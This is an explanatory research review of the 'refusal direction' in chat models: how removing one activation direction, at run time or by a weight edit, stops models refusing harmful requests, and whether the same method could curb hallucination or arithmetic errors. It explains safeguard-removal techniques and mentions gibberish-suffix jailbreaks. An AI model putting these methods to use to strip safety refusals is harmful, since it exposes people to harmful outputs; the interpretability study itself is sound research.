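# Does removing a single direction, which stops language models refusing, also work on hallucination, wrong maths answers and unfriendly outputs?

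## What is the refusal direction, and what does removing it do?

Chat models such as Llama and Qwen usually refuse requests that their developers consider harmful. In 2024, researchers found that in many of these models, refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers now call this the refusal direction. Removing it made the models mostly stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests.

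The method compares a model's activations on two groups of texts, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. Nothing in it is specific to refusal, so it might also stop a model from inventing facts, getting sums wrong or being hostile to the user. To judge whether it could, we need to know exactly what the researchers did in the refusal case, which takes a little linear algebra.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported this result in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which they presented at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They had posted a first write-up, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on a research forum on 27 April 2024. They originally looked for the "circuit" behind refusal, meaning the specific model components that together produce it. They found the rough outline of one but learned little from it,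 so they looked for a direction instead.

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote in a review comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that steering vectors are older than the paper, although readers often credit it with introducing them. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations along a direction. Nanda had already thought it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions, and had not expected the paper to be a big deal.

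### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. If a token's starting list is x₀ and the first three layers add d₁, d₂ and d₃, its residual stream after those layers is x₀ + d₁ + d₂ + d₃. The model turns the final total into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the residual stream at one layer and one token, and in the models discussed here it has a few thousand entries.

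A list of numbers x is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry, so we can measure how far it extends in a given direction. If u is a vector of length one, the component of x along u is the dot product u·x, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The hope is that, for some concepts, there is a u for which this component is high when the concept is present in the text and low when it is absent.

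The best-known evidence for this predates chat models. In the word vectors of early language networks, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same direction separated male from female in both pairs. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace how this observation grew into the general claim that networks represent features as directions. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false. For instance, several language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. Many examples support the weak version, but as Lee and colleagues point out, evidence that one feature is a direction does not justify claiming that another is. Success with refusal therefore doesn't show that hallucination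 has a direction too, and that has to be tested separately.

Whether a researcher finds a direction also depends on how they define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. The experimenters used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99 per cent accurate. Both kinds of probe describe the same board, so anyone who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of it. A researcher who looks for "wrong answer" could make the same mistake if the model represents a different distinction.

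### From two groups of prompts to one vector

The recipe of Arditi and colleagues goes like this:

1. Collect a contrast set: one group of prompts with the property of interest and one without.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations.
3. Average the activations over each group and subtract: r = mean(with) − mean(without).
4. Repeat this for different layers and token positions, which gives many candidate vectors, and keep the one that does best on separate validation prompts.

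The vector r is the difference-in-means direction. For refusal, the "with" group contained harmful instructions and the "without" group contained harmless ones. Using 128 training prompts in each group was enough.

Averaging helps because any two prompts differ in many ways, such as topic, length and phrasing. If the groups are well matched, most of these differences cancel out and the systematic one remains. But averaging keeps *every* systematic difference, wanted or not. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) says that any direction derived from a limited contrast set may mix in other factors that happen to occur alongside the target. Harmful instructions differ from harmless ones in subject matter and vocabulary, as well as in whether the model is about to refuse, and subtracting the averages can't separate these differences.

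In the fourth step, Arditi and colleagues scored each candidate vector by its effect on the model. A good vector had to reduce refusal when removed, cause refusal when added, and otherwise change the model's behaviour as little as possible. The chosen direction had therefore already passed a small causal test, which the main experiments repeated on new prompts. Using the same method on another behaviour requires a comparable score, based on some automatic way to tell whether the behaviour got weaker. This is harder for wrong facts than for refusals, which are easy to spot.

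### The arithmetic of removal

A toy case with only three numbers per activation shows the whole calculation. Suppose the average is (4, 3, 1) over texts with the behaviour and (1, −1, 1) over texts without it. Then

r = (4, 3, 1) − (1, −1, 1) = (3, 4, 0).

The length of r is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing r by its length gives the unit vector u = r/|r| = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third component is 0 because the third number has the same average in both groups, no matter how much it varies between texts.

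Directional ablation, or removal, sets the component along u to zero:

x′ = x − u(u·x).

For example, the activation x = (2, 1, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2 along u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removal subtracts 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose component along u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Components at right angles to u don't change. The third coordinate is still 5, and the component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) is 1 both before and after the edit. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, removal likewise sets the component along one direction to zero and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged at the place where it acts. Later layers compute with the altered activation, so the edit can still change their outputs.

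Arditi and colleagues remove the refusal direction at every layer and every token, because if they removed it only once, a later layer could add it back.

The other operation, activation addition, shifts the activation by a fixed amount, x′ = x + r. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at one layer only. One can also subtract r, but this is different from removing the direction. In the toy example, the average along u is 4.8 with the behaviour and −0.2 without it. Subtracting r lowers each text's component along u by 5, so a text at 4.8 moves to −0.2, the average without the behaviour. But a text that started at −0.2 moves to −5.2, far from both averages. Removal sends both texts to 0.

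An appendix to the paper compares removing the direction with subtracting it on real models. Subtraction pushes the activations of harmless prompts away from their usual range and makes the model's predictions on ordinary text worse. Removal also happens to suit refusal because, as Arditi explained in the discussion under the first write-up, harmless prompts already have a component of roughly zero along the refusal direction, so setting it to zero barely changes them. This may not be true of other behaviours, and for those an affine edit, which resets the component to its average when the behaviour is absent, may work better.

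Someone who wants the change to be permanent can put it into the model's weights. Each vector that a layer adds to the residual stream comes out of a multiplication Wh, where W is a matrix of learned weights and h is whatever the layer has computed so far. Replace W by

W′ = W − u(uᵀW).

Then W′h = Wh − u(u·Wh), which is the removal formula applied to the layer's output. In the toy case, a column (2, 1, 5) of the matrix becomes (0.8, −0.6, 5), by the same calculation as before. The residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and these outputs, so if none of them has a component along u, the sum has none either. Replacing every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that supplies the starting vectors, therefore makes the model behave exactly as it would under removal at run time. Arditi and colleagues prove this equivalence in an appendix. The weight edit involves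 no training.

### What happened in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues applied the method to 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found a separate direction for each.

The removal test used 100 new harmful instructions in ten categories. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, but removing the direction made refusal rates fall steeply in every model. Refusals were counted by looking for stock phrases in the answers. A separate classifier also judged whether the answers were harmful, because a broken model that endlessly repeats one word doesn't refuse either. The harmful content did appear, so the edit had removed refusal and left the ability to answer in place.

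Arditi and colleagues also tested adding the vector instead of removing it. The models then refused harmless instructions that they normally carry out.

The two tests support different claims. If removing the direction stops refusal, then refusal depended on it, at least for prompts like these. If adding the direction while the model processes a harmless prompt makes it refuse, then the direction is enough to trigger refusal without any harmful content in the request. A linear probe could have shown only that the model's activations contain information about harmfulness, and a model can carry information that doesn't affect its behaviour.

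The paper also has evidence from attacks that people had already found without using the refusal direction. In these attacks, a string of near-gibberish added to a harmful request gets a model to comply. The researchers measured the component along the refusal direction in one of the smaller models, with and without such a string. The string suppressed this component at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, and a random string of the same length suppressed it much less. This adds only a little evidence, because it is a correlation in a single model.

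The 2024 evidence was strong for its time in scale and consistency, but it covers only open chat models from 2023 and 2024. In their first write-up, Arditi and colleagues said they were not certain that the finding would hold for larger models or for models with a different kind of fine-tuning.

### Side effects, and what the direction stands for

Arditi and colleagues ran the edited models on general benchmarks to check whether removing the direction had damaged their other abilities. Scores stayed close to the originals on MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (maths word problems for schoolchildren). The maths result has some bearing on the wider question, because it means that a model can lose one habit while its arithmetic stays about the same.

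TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions, was the exception. After the edit, accuracy fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each of the five families. Each drop is small and might be noise on its own, but chance is a poor explanation for all five models getting worse. Arditi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA includes questions on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a good answer often resembles a refusal because the model has to reject the premise. That explanation seems plausible. It would also mean that refusing and telling the truth are not wholly separate inside these models, and that an edit aimed at one can slightly weaken the other.

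The paper uses the name "refusal direction" for convenience and leaves open what the direction represents, which might be harm, danger, or something with no simple human name. The experiments can't distinguish a direction that means "this request is harmful" from one that means "decline now", because both would pass the same two tests if recognising harm reliably led the model to decline.

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues examined the chat models' directions in the corresponding base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had chat or safety training. The directions already separated harmful from harmless instructions there, so safety training probably did not create them from nothing. A likely explanation is that the base models had some representation connected with harm and later training linked refusal to it, though the paper doesn't prove this. If so, removal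 worked on refusal partly because a suitable representation already existed for training to use. It is much less obvious that anything similar lies behind a wrong answer in arithmetic.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also question the "single" in the earlier paper's title. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, they find geometrically distinct directions for different types of refusal, though steering along any of them has nearly the same effect.

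### A reader's question

In a comment on the April write-up, one reader asked which other behaviours the technique could prevent, and whether it would work for unfriendliness, hallucination, wrong maths answers, or maths answers that are wrong in one specific way.

Nanda replied that there had been a fair amount of work on steering, with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and truthfulness among the targets. In that work people found a vector and injected it, and it seemed to work "decently well". One of the two examples in the reply was Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They built their vectors from multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer, and the vector was the average difference in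 activations between the two. They then added or subtracted it while the model answered 50 new questions. Their score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour. For three of their seven behaviours, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored as follows:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
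| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

"Decently well" is a fair description of the hallucination result, although picking the letter of a made-up answer is very different from making something up in free text. It overstates the sycophancy result in this model, where subtracting the vector lowered the score somewhat, but adding it lowered the score too. Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate free-text answers, and they report that all seven behaviours moved in the intended direction on that test.

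According to the April write-up, the earlier work showed that steering changed multiple-choice answers on refusal but was not effective at bypassing refusals in open-ended text. Nanda replied that the team had also found it hard to bypass refusal by adding a steering vector, and had succeeded by removing a direction instead. Nanda had not seen removal used much elsewhere, but said the team might have missed some references.

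Arditi answered the same question by pointing to at least one precedent, the 2023 work of Belrose and colleagues, whose "concept erasure" is close to what the refusal paper does. They had erased gender and parts of speech, which are properties of the text a model reads, not habits of the model. So as far as anyone in the thread could say, nobody had tested removal on the reader's four cases.

Arditi also offered a guess in the discussion, warning that it might be wrong, about when to add or subtract a vector and when to remove a direction. Some features seem continuous. Sentiment, for example, runs from very bad to excellent, so adding and subtracting both make sense. Other features seem to be either on or off, and refusal seemed to be one of these. On this view, adding the vector turns such a feature on and removing the direction turns it off, while subtracting the vector goes past "off"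 to a state the model has never been in. Arditi thought that anyone studying a new direction should include removal among the things they try.

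## What would count as success on another behaviour?

Suppose a researcher compares hallucinated answers with sound ones, computes a direction, and reports having found "the hallucination direction". That could mean any of five things:

1. The component along the direction shows whether the behaviour is present.
2. Adding the direction makes the behaviour appear.
3. Removing the direction stops the behaviour in cases where it would have arisen naturally.
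4. The effect carries over to kinds of prompt that the contrast set did not include.
5. Little else about the model changes.

For refusal, Arditi and colleagues had evidence for all five claims. For hallucination and wrong maths answers, the claim about removal matters most, because the question is whether the technique could prevent them. It is often easier to detect or induce a behaviour, but neither result shows whether removing a direction would stop it.

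### Reading, inducing and stopping

A linear probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports an example in Google's Gemma model. A direction in the activations distinguished earlier gains and losses that were already settled from those that existed only on paper, even on prompts that weren't used to compute it. But steering along this direction did not reliably change how much risk the model took in its next choice.

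A probe can also be partly right, picking up some features the model uses along with many it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B and split the activations into many simpler features. They ranked these features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how much they affected the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Deleting features that the probe and the model shared changed up to 27 per cent of outputs, compared with 6 per cent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones.

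Adding a direction can show that it is able to cause a behaviour without showing that removing it would stop the behaviour. For example, a later layer might produce the behaviour whenever the component along u or along another direction v is above 3. If both components are near zero for some text, adding 5u triggers the behaviour. But if the behaviour normally occurs because the component along v is high, removing u does not stop it. Adding u has then induced the behaviour through a mechanism that the model may rarely use on its own.

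Something similar seems to happen with the language a model writes in. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a language direction reliably changed the output language across several model families. Removing it had a strong effect in some settings but did not completely erase the information about language, so the models probably represent that information elsewhere too.

Success also depends on what the model does once the behaviour stops. A model that stops refusing answers the question, which it could already do, but one that stops giving a particular wrong answer might give another, decline, or produce gibberish. A test on maths therefore has to check that removing the direction increases the number of right answers.

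Whether an effect carries over to new prompts depends on how much they differ from the original ones. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering vectors on 50 prompts that were not used to compute them. Some resembled the original prompts, and others changed the topic or genre. Testing on varied prompts helps to show whether a direction captures the behaviour itself or only features of the examples used to compute it.

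A low hallucination rate alone proves little, because a model that declines every question never hallucinates. Almost any edit also makes a network somewhat worse, so researchers need to compare the side effects with those of an unrelated edit of the same size. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran this control in *LEACE*, where they erased information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, erasing parts of speech with their own method, also called LEACE, raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, and an older method raised it to 3.24. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. They concluded that using only the older method would have led them to overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech, because that method damages other information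 too.

### What the two groups of texts differ in

Refusal is convenient to study because anyone can sort instructions into harmful and harmless by reading them, before running the model. With errors, a researcher usually has to run the model to find out which prompts lead to wrong answers, and these prompts tend to be harder, or about more obscure subjects, than the ones the model gets right. Subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for the other therefore captures these differences in difficulty and subject, along with any trace of the error itself.

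A small example shows how badly this can go. Say a model answers 100 easy questions, 90 of them correctly, and 100 hard ones, 30 of them correctly. Suppose one number in its activations is 0 for easy questions and 8 for hard ones, and another is 0 when the answer will be right and 1 when it will be wrong. Of the 80 wrong answers, 70 are to hard questions, so the average activation over wrong answers is (7, 1). Of the 120 right answers, 30 are to hard questions, which gives an average of (2, 0). The difference is

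r = (7, 1) − (2, 0) = (5, 1),

which is mostly difficulty. Removing this direction shrinks the gap between hard and easy questions from 8 to about 1.6. But 98 per cent of the gap between right and wrong answers to equally hard questions is still there.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports that probes could read a problem's difficulty from model activations at every layer, although surface features of the problem text explained about half of the variation in the probe's output. Pushing a Qwen model's activations along the probe's direction did not change the length of the model's reasoning. A direction computed from right and wrong answers could therefore predict errors well but mostly represent difficulty, and editing it could have very little effect.

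Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for this problem in factual questions. Question sets often combine easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe for wrong answers can then succeed just by detecting a recent date. Kazei's set of 784 questions also includes obscure questions about older facts, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. Kazei compared each probe with simple classifiers that used the question's words, length, year, subject and expected difficulty instead of the model's activations.

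On Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the probe for correct answers beat the best of these classifiers by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. On the obscure questions alone, it did 2.5 points worse. So the question alone was enough to predict nearly everything the probe could. The result was different for Llama 3.2 3B, where the probe beat the classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of trivia questions. Some models seem to carry information about their own errors that can't be inferred from the question, and a better contrast set might isolate it in those models.

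### Prompts, responses and opposed instructions

Arditi and colleagues contrasted prompts, but one can also keep the prompt fixed and vary the response, as Panickssery and colleagues did with the letters of multiple-choice answers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) applies this to mistakes by presenting each problem twice, once clean and once with a corrupted value, so that difficulty and topic cancel out. The two versions still differ in digits, units, magnitude and length, so the researchers also tested their probe on types of error they had left out of its training.

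The experimenters also inserted these mistakes themselves, so the direction may represent "this text contains an error" without being what leads a model to make one. Asking a model the same question many times and contrasting its own right and wrong answers would address the reader's question more directly, though this only works for questions it gets right some of the time.

Researchers can also get examples of a behaviour by asking the model for it. For truthfulness, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* pairs a request for an accurate summary of an event with a request to make up plausible details about it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, each built from one prompt with the behaviour either expressed or suppressed. Opposed instructions give clean examples of almost any behaviour, but inventing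 details on request differs from hallucinating, where the model invents them even though the user wanted facts. The direction may encode the instruction to invent things, and removing it might then have no effect on a model that hallucinates without being told to.

Sometimes there is no matched opposite. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to take the average over texts with the behaviour and subtract the average over the whole dataset. If a fraction p of the dataset shows the behaviour, then

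mean(with) − mean(all) = (1 − p) × (mean(with) − mean(without)).

So the shortcut gives the same direction as the plain comparison, but with a shorter vector, and that direction still includes any difference in difficulty or topic.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of contrast matters. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. They built seven kinds of contrast from different combinations of appended answers, opposed instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between them ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding the vectors worked on average for all seven kinds, and none was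 clearly the best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same question, adds that the different kinds tended to do well or badly on the same behaviours.

Adding the vector made the intended answer *less* likely on about a third of individual questions, which the averages don't show. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour.

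These results are fairly reassuring about adding a vector, but less so about removing one. If two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 both induce a behaviour, removing the direction of one leaves more than 99 per cent of the other's length. Braun and colleagues tested only addition, and say they are unsure whether their results apply to projection-based methods, such as removal.

### When zero is the wrong target

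Even with a clean direction, one still has to decide what value to set the component to. Suppose the component along u averages −6 when the behaviour is absent and −1 when it is present, so higher values go with more of the behaviour. Removal sets the component to 0, which is above both averages. This may strengthen the behaviour where it was present and even bring it out where it was absent.

An affine edit avoids this. If m is the average activation when the behaviour is absent, the edit is

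x′ = x − u(u·x) + u(u·m).

The first two terms are ordinary removal. The last term puts back the component that m has along u, which is −6 in this example. The difference-in-means vector r has length 5 here, so the possible edits compare like this:

| Component along u | Text with the behaviour | Text without it |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | −1 | −6 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting r | −6 | −11 |
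| Affine edit | −6 | −6 |

For refusal, the last term is close to zero, so plain removal does almost the same thing. For any other behaviour, a researcher would have to measure the two averages first.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) proposed this edit and tested it on refusal in ten open models. The full version also adds a chosen multiple of r, written αr. In the example, the component is then −6 + 5α, so α = 0 gives the average without the behaviour and α = 1 gives the average with it. In Llama 3 8B, when they only added the refusal vector, whether the model refused still depended on the prompt as well as on α. With the affine edit, it depended mostly on α, although nearly complete control required α values of about −0.5 and 1.5, somewhat beyond the two averages.

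Their most striking case was Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer like most chat models. Plain removal reduced its output to a jumble of numbers and word fragments, while the affine edit kept its text coherent. A single case is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. Still, a failed removal is weak evidence that a behaviour has no direction, because the removal may have failed only because it used the wrong zero point. The affine edit does not always avoid damage, however. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that activations in the last layer cluster far from zero, so plain removal there can disturb ordinary text, and that in some models the affine edit disturbs it too.

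### Earlier attempts to erase a concept

Researchers were removing directions years before anyone did it to chat models. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) tried to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors learned from Google News articles. It computed a gender direction from ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", then set the component along this direction to zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse".

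The researchers also ran into a version of the zero-point problem. Both "male" and "female" fell on the female side of zero, so they had to measure from the midpoint between the two words to keep them distinct. They also found that gender could affect how neutral words relate to each other. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football".

Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the gender information had survived the edit. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations and grouped the edited vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original associations 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy, down from 98.3. The edit had set the components along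 the gender direction to zero, but "nurse" was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

Belrose and colleagues later proved that an edit hides a concept from every linear classifier if and only if it gives the groups the same average activation. The best linear classifier then does no better than a constant guess. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, so its average score over a group is w·(group average) + b. If the groups have the same average activation, they get the same average score whatever w and b are. Removing the difference-in-means direction meets this condition, since the two averages differ only along that direction. LEACE meets it with the smallest possible average change to the activations.

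The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose every text in one group has the value 0, while half the texts in the other have −3 and half have 3. Both groups average 0, but anything that responds to distance from zero can tell them apart. The later layers of a language model are not linear, so they could still use this kind of difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute the edit.

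He and colleagues also prove that when the concept to be erased tends to occur together with a property one wants to keep, making the overall averages equal must either remove the linear signal for that property or leave the concept readable among texts that share it. In the example with 200 questions, where difficulty is the other property, removing (5, 1) gives right and wrong answers the same overall average, so no linear classifier can separate them across the whole set. Among the hard questions alone, however, right and wrong answers are almost as far apart as before. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues used LEACE to erase whether a patient had a chest tube, but this was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

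Better erasure doesn't guarantee better control of behaviour. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer at a time in BERT, an older language model, the edit did the most harm at layer 11, although probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. Marshall and colleagues tried the erasure method LEACE on refusal in preliminary experiments, and it did not make their control more consistent and in many cases made it worse.

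## Is refusal really one direction, and is removing it clean?

Refusal is a useful guide to other behaviours only if the 2024 result holds up. Researchers have since tested whether one direction controls refusal and whether removing it leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. One direction controls most refusals of harmful requests, but it has much less effect on other kinds of refusal. Other directions can also control refusal, and edited models behave differently even on tasks where there is nothing to refuse.

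### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, for example when a user asks about a photo without attaching it or asks a chatbot what it had for breakfast. Joad and colleagues built eleven sets of prompts from four existing benchmarks. Six sets concern safety and content policy, two concern things the model can't do, two contain requests too vague or incomplete to answer, and one contains harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For each set, they computed a difference-in-means direction using 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that don't.

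In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to a right angle. Yet adding any of the eleven had nearly the same effect on refusal rates, which rose together for harmful and harmless prompts. The wording of the refusals differed more. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete requests made it give short expressions of confusion.

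The similarity is partly a ceiling effect. At the main strength reported for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92 per cent of both harmful and harmless prompts, which left little room for the directions to differ. Joad and colleagues did see broadly the same trade-off at lower strengths. In the Llama and Qwen models they tested, though, the direction from incomplete requests produced refusal rates of only 65 and 50 per cent on harmful prompts, while all the others reached at least 88 per cent.

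Removal had less uniform effects. Removing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of impossible, vague or incomplete requests. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets suppressed refusal much more broadly. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many simpler features. They found a small set of features shared by all kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one or a few kinds.

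A toy example shows how a component shared by two refusal directions can make addition look simple and removal look complicated. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first of three numbers in its activation is high enough. Safety refusals lie along (1, 1, 0) and refusals of incomplete requests along (1, 0, 1), so the cosine between the two directions is 0.5. Adding either direction raises the first number by the same amount and can trigger a refusal. Removing the safety direction reduces a safety activation such as (4, 4, 0) to zero. But the activation for an incomplete request, (4, 0, 4), has a component of 2.83 along the unit vector (0.71, 0.71, 0), and subtracting that leaves (2, −2, 4). The first number has only halved, so the model may well still refuse.

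Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions an edit needs before extra ones stop helping, using a small Qwen model and a Llama model. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was nearly enough, and several distinct directions worked about equally well. They also made the models refuse harmless questions by instructing them to refuse everything. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals.

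So the single direction seems to be specific to refusals that safety training produces. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that the geometry of refusal roughly matches the changes that training on refusals makes to activations, and that training on more varied opening phrases can spread refusal over more directions. If this is right, refusal is close to one-dimensional partly because developers teach models to refuse in much the same words each time. This explanation wouldn't apply to wrong maths answers, which developers don't train models to give.

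### Recognising harm and declining to help

Arditi and colleagues couldn't tell whether their direction represented "this request is harmful" or "decline now". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that chat models expect.

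The model's mistakes help distinguish harmfulness from refusal, because in these cases it accepts harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the instruction, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it went on to accept were close to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were close to those of harmless requests that the model also accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position therefore tracks whether the request is harmful, and the later one tracks whether the model is about to refuse.

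Subtracting averages at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the usual steering test can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, a model's output is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction doesn't change it.

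A reader of the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" is an answer here, and that a direction that produced refusal should have made the model decline to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallower level, by making the model use words that express refusal in the given context. The cake example is weak evidence for this, since a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". Harmful requests are a better test because the unedited model answers "Certainly" to them. Adding the refusal direction changes that answer to "No", as the shallower account predicts.

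Evidence from removal also supports this. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed the refusal direction from OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, then trained fresh probes for moral concepts. The probes had perfect accuracy before and after. Perfect accuracy can hide some damage, so the behavioural result is more informative. In one model, the original and edited versions differed by only 0.02 in their score on 48 forced-choice moral scenarios.

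Removing the direction thus seems to affect a late step, after the model has recognised something about a request and before it words its response. That helps explain why the edited models remain so capable. It also makes refusal a somewhat special case, because a wrong sum may not come from a separate late step that an edit could remove.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, didn't rely on averages. They searched directly for directions that control refusal, and found many. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five directions at right angles to each other whose mixtures also control refusal. The mixtures have the form

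r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0.

Combinations of refusal directions with non-negative weights form a cone. For two perpendicular directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. Negative weights are excluded because they would reduce refusal. Larger cones are less reliable because more of the directions inside them have little effect, and this happens at a smaller cone size in small models than in large ones.

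Directions at right angles may still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one such direction, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that nearly passed this test and whose removal reduced refusal. The effect weakened as they looked for more directions, either because the search got harder or because a model has only a few such directions.

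This weakens the 2024 result less than it might seem. If removing any one of several independent directions weakens refusal, then refusal seems to depend on all of them together, which would make it easy to stop. Hallucination could instead work like the earlier example, in which either of two components was enough to trigger the behaviour, so removing one would not stop it. We can't tell which arrangement a behaviour has just from knowing that it involves several directions.

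### When only the wording changes

Researchers often count refusals by looking for stock phrases, so an edit that changes the phrasing can be mistaken for one that stops the model refusing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) examined this in Gemma 2 9B by comparing harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. The model refused both, but the directions for the two kinds of request were about 75 degrees apart.

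They then switched off the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most closely tied to the questions about itself. Judged by stock phrases, refusals of these questions fell from 100 to 35 per cent. GPT-4o mini, which read the answers, gave a different picture:

| Type of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Formal refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

Much of the apparent success came from models dodging requests instead of refusing them. Switching off features tied to harmful requests in a late layer similarly changed the style of responses, replacing "I cannot" with impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous.

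Khindkar and Povarova also added the harm direction while the model answered questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of them, but safety vocabulary such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 hits per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size gave at most 2.2. The experiment used ten prompts and one model family, so the exact numbers don't mean much, although the gap is wide.

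*Perturbation Probing* (2026) found the same change of style with a different method. Switching off 50 individual neurons in Qwen3-4B mostly replaced "I'm unable to assist" with statements that what the user asked for was illegal and unethical, so the model still refused in substance.

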